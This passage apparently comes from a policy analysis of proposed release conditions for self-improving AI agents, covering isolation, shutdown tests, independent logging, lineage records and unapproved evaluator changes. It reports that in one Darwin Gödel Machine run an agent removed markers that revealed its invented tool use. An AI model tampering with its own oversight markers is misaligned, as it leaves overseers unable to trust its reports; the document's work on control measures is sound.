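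Rana and Singh's more specific conditions for release would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require isolated testing, variants that developers can revoke, shutdown tests and independent logs of risky tool use. The Darwin Gödel Machine would meet the conditions on isolation and self-deployment. It would fail the one on independent logging in the run where an agent removed the markers that revealed invented tool use, because those markers were in code the agent could edit. A log outside the agent's reach would have blocked that exploit.

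They also propose lineage records for prompts, tools, merges and reward models, among other things. KernelEvolve and AgentDiscover already store each candidate's score and ancestry, so keeping such records should take little extra work. The reward model records are important because they would show changes of evaluator, such as the succession of AI reviewers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. But recording a change afterwards does not require anyone to approve it. The five properties cover where the selection pressure comes from, but not whether it can change without permission. A sixth question, about who must agree before the final evaluator changes, would cover this.

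The assessment would be hardest to apply to systems that keep evolving while in use. Rana and Singh give the example of Continual Harness, an agent that revises its prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run and can also update its model. The other loops produce a finished artifact that a company can test and accept or reject. An agent like Continual Harness may change again an hour after passing, so applying a threshold once, at release, would not be enough. A regulator would have to limit what the agent may change and repeat the tests during use.
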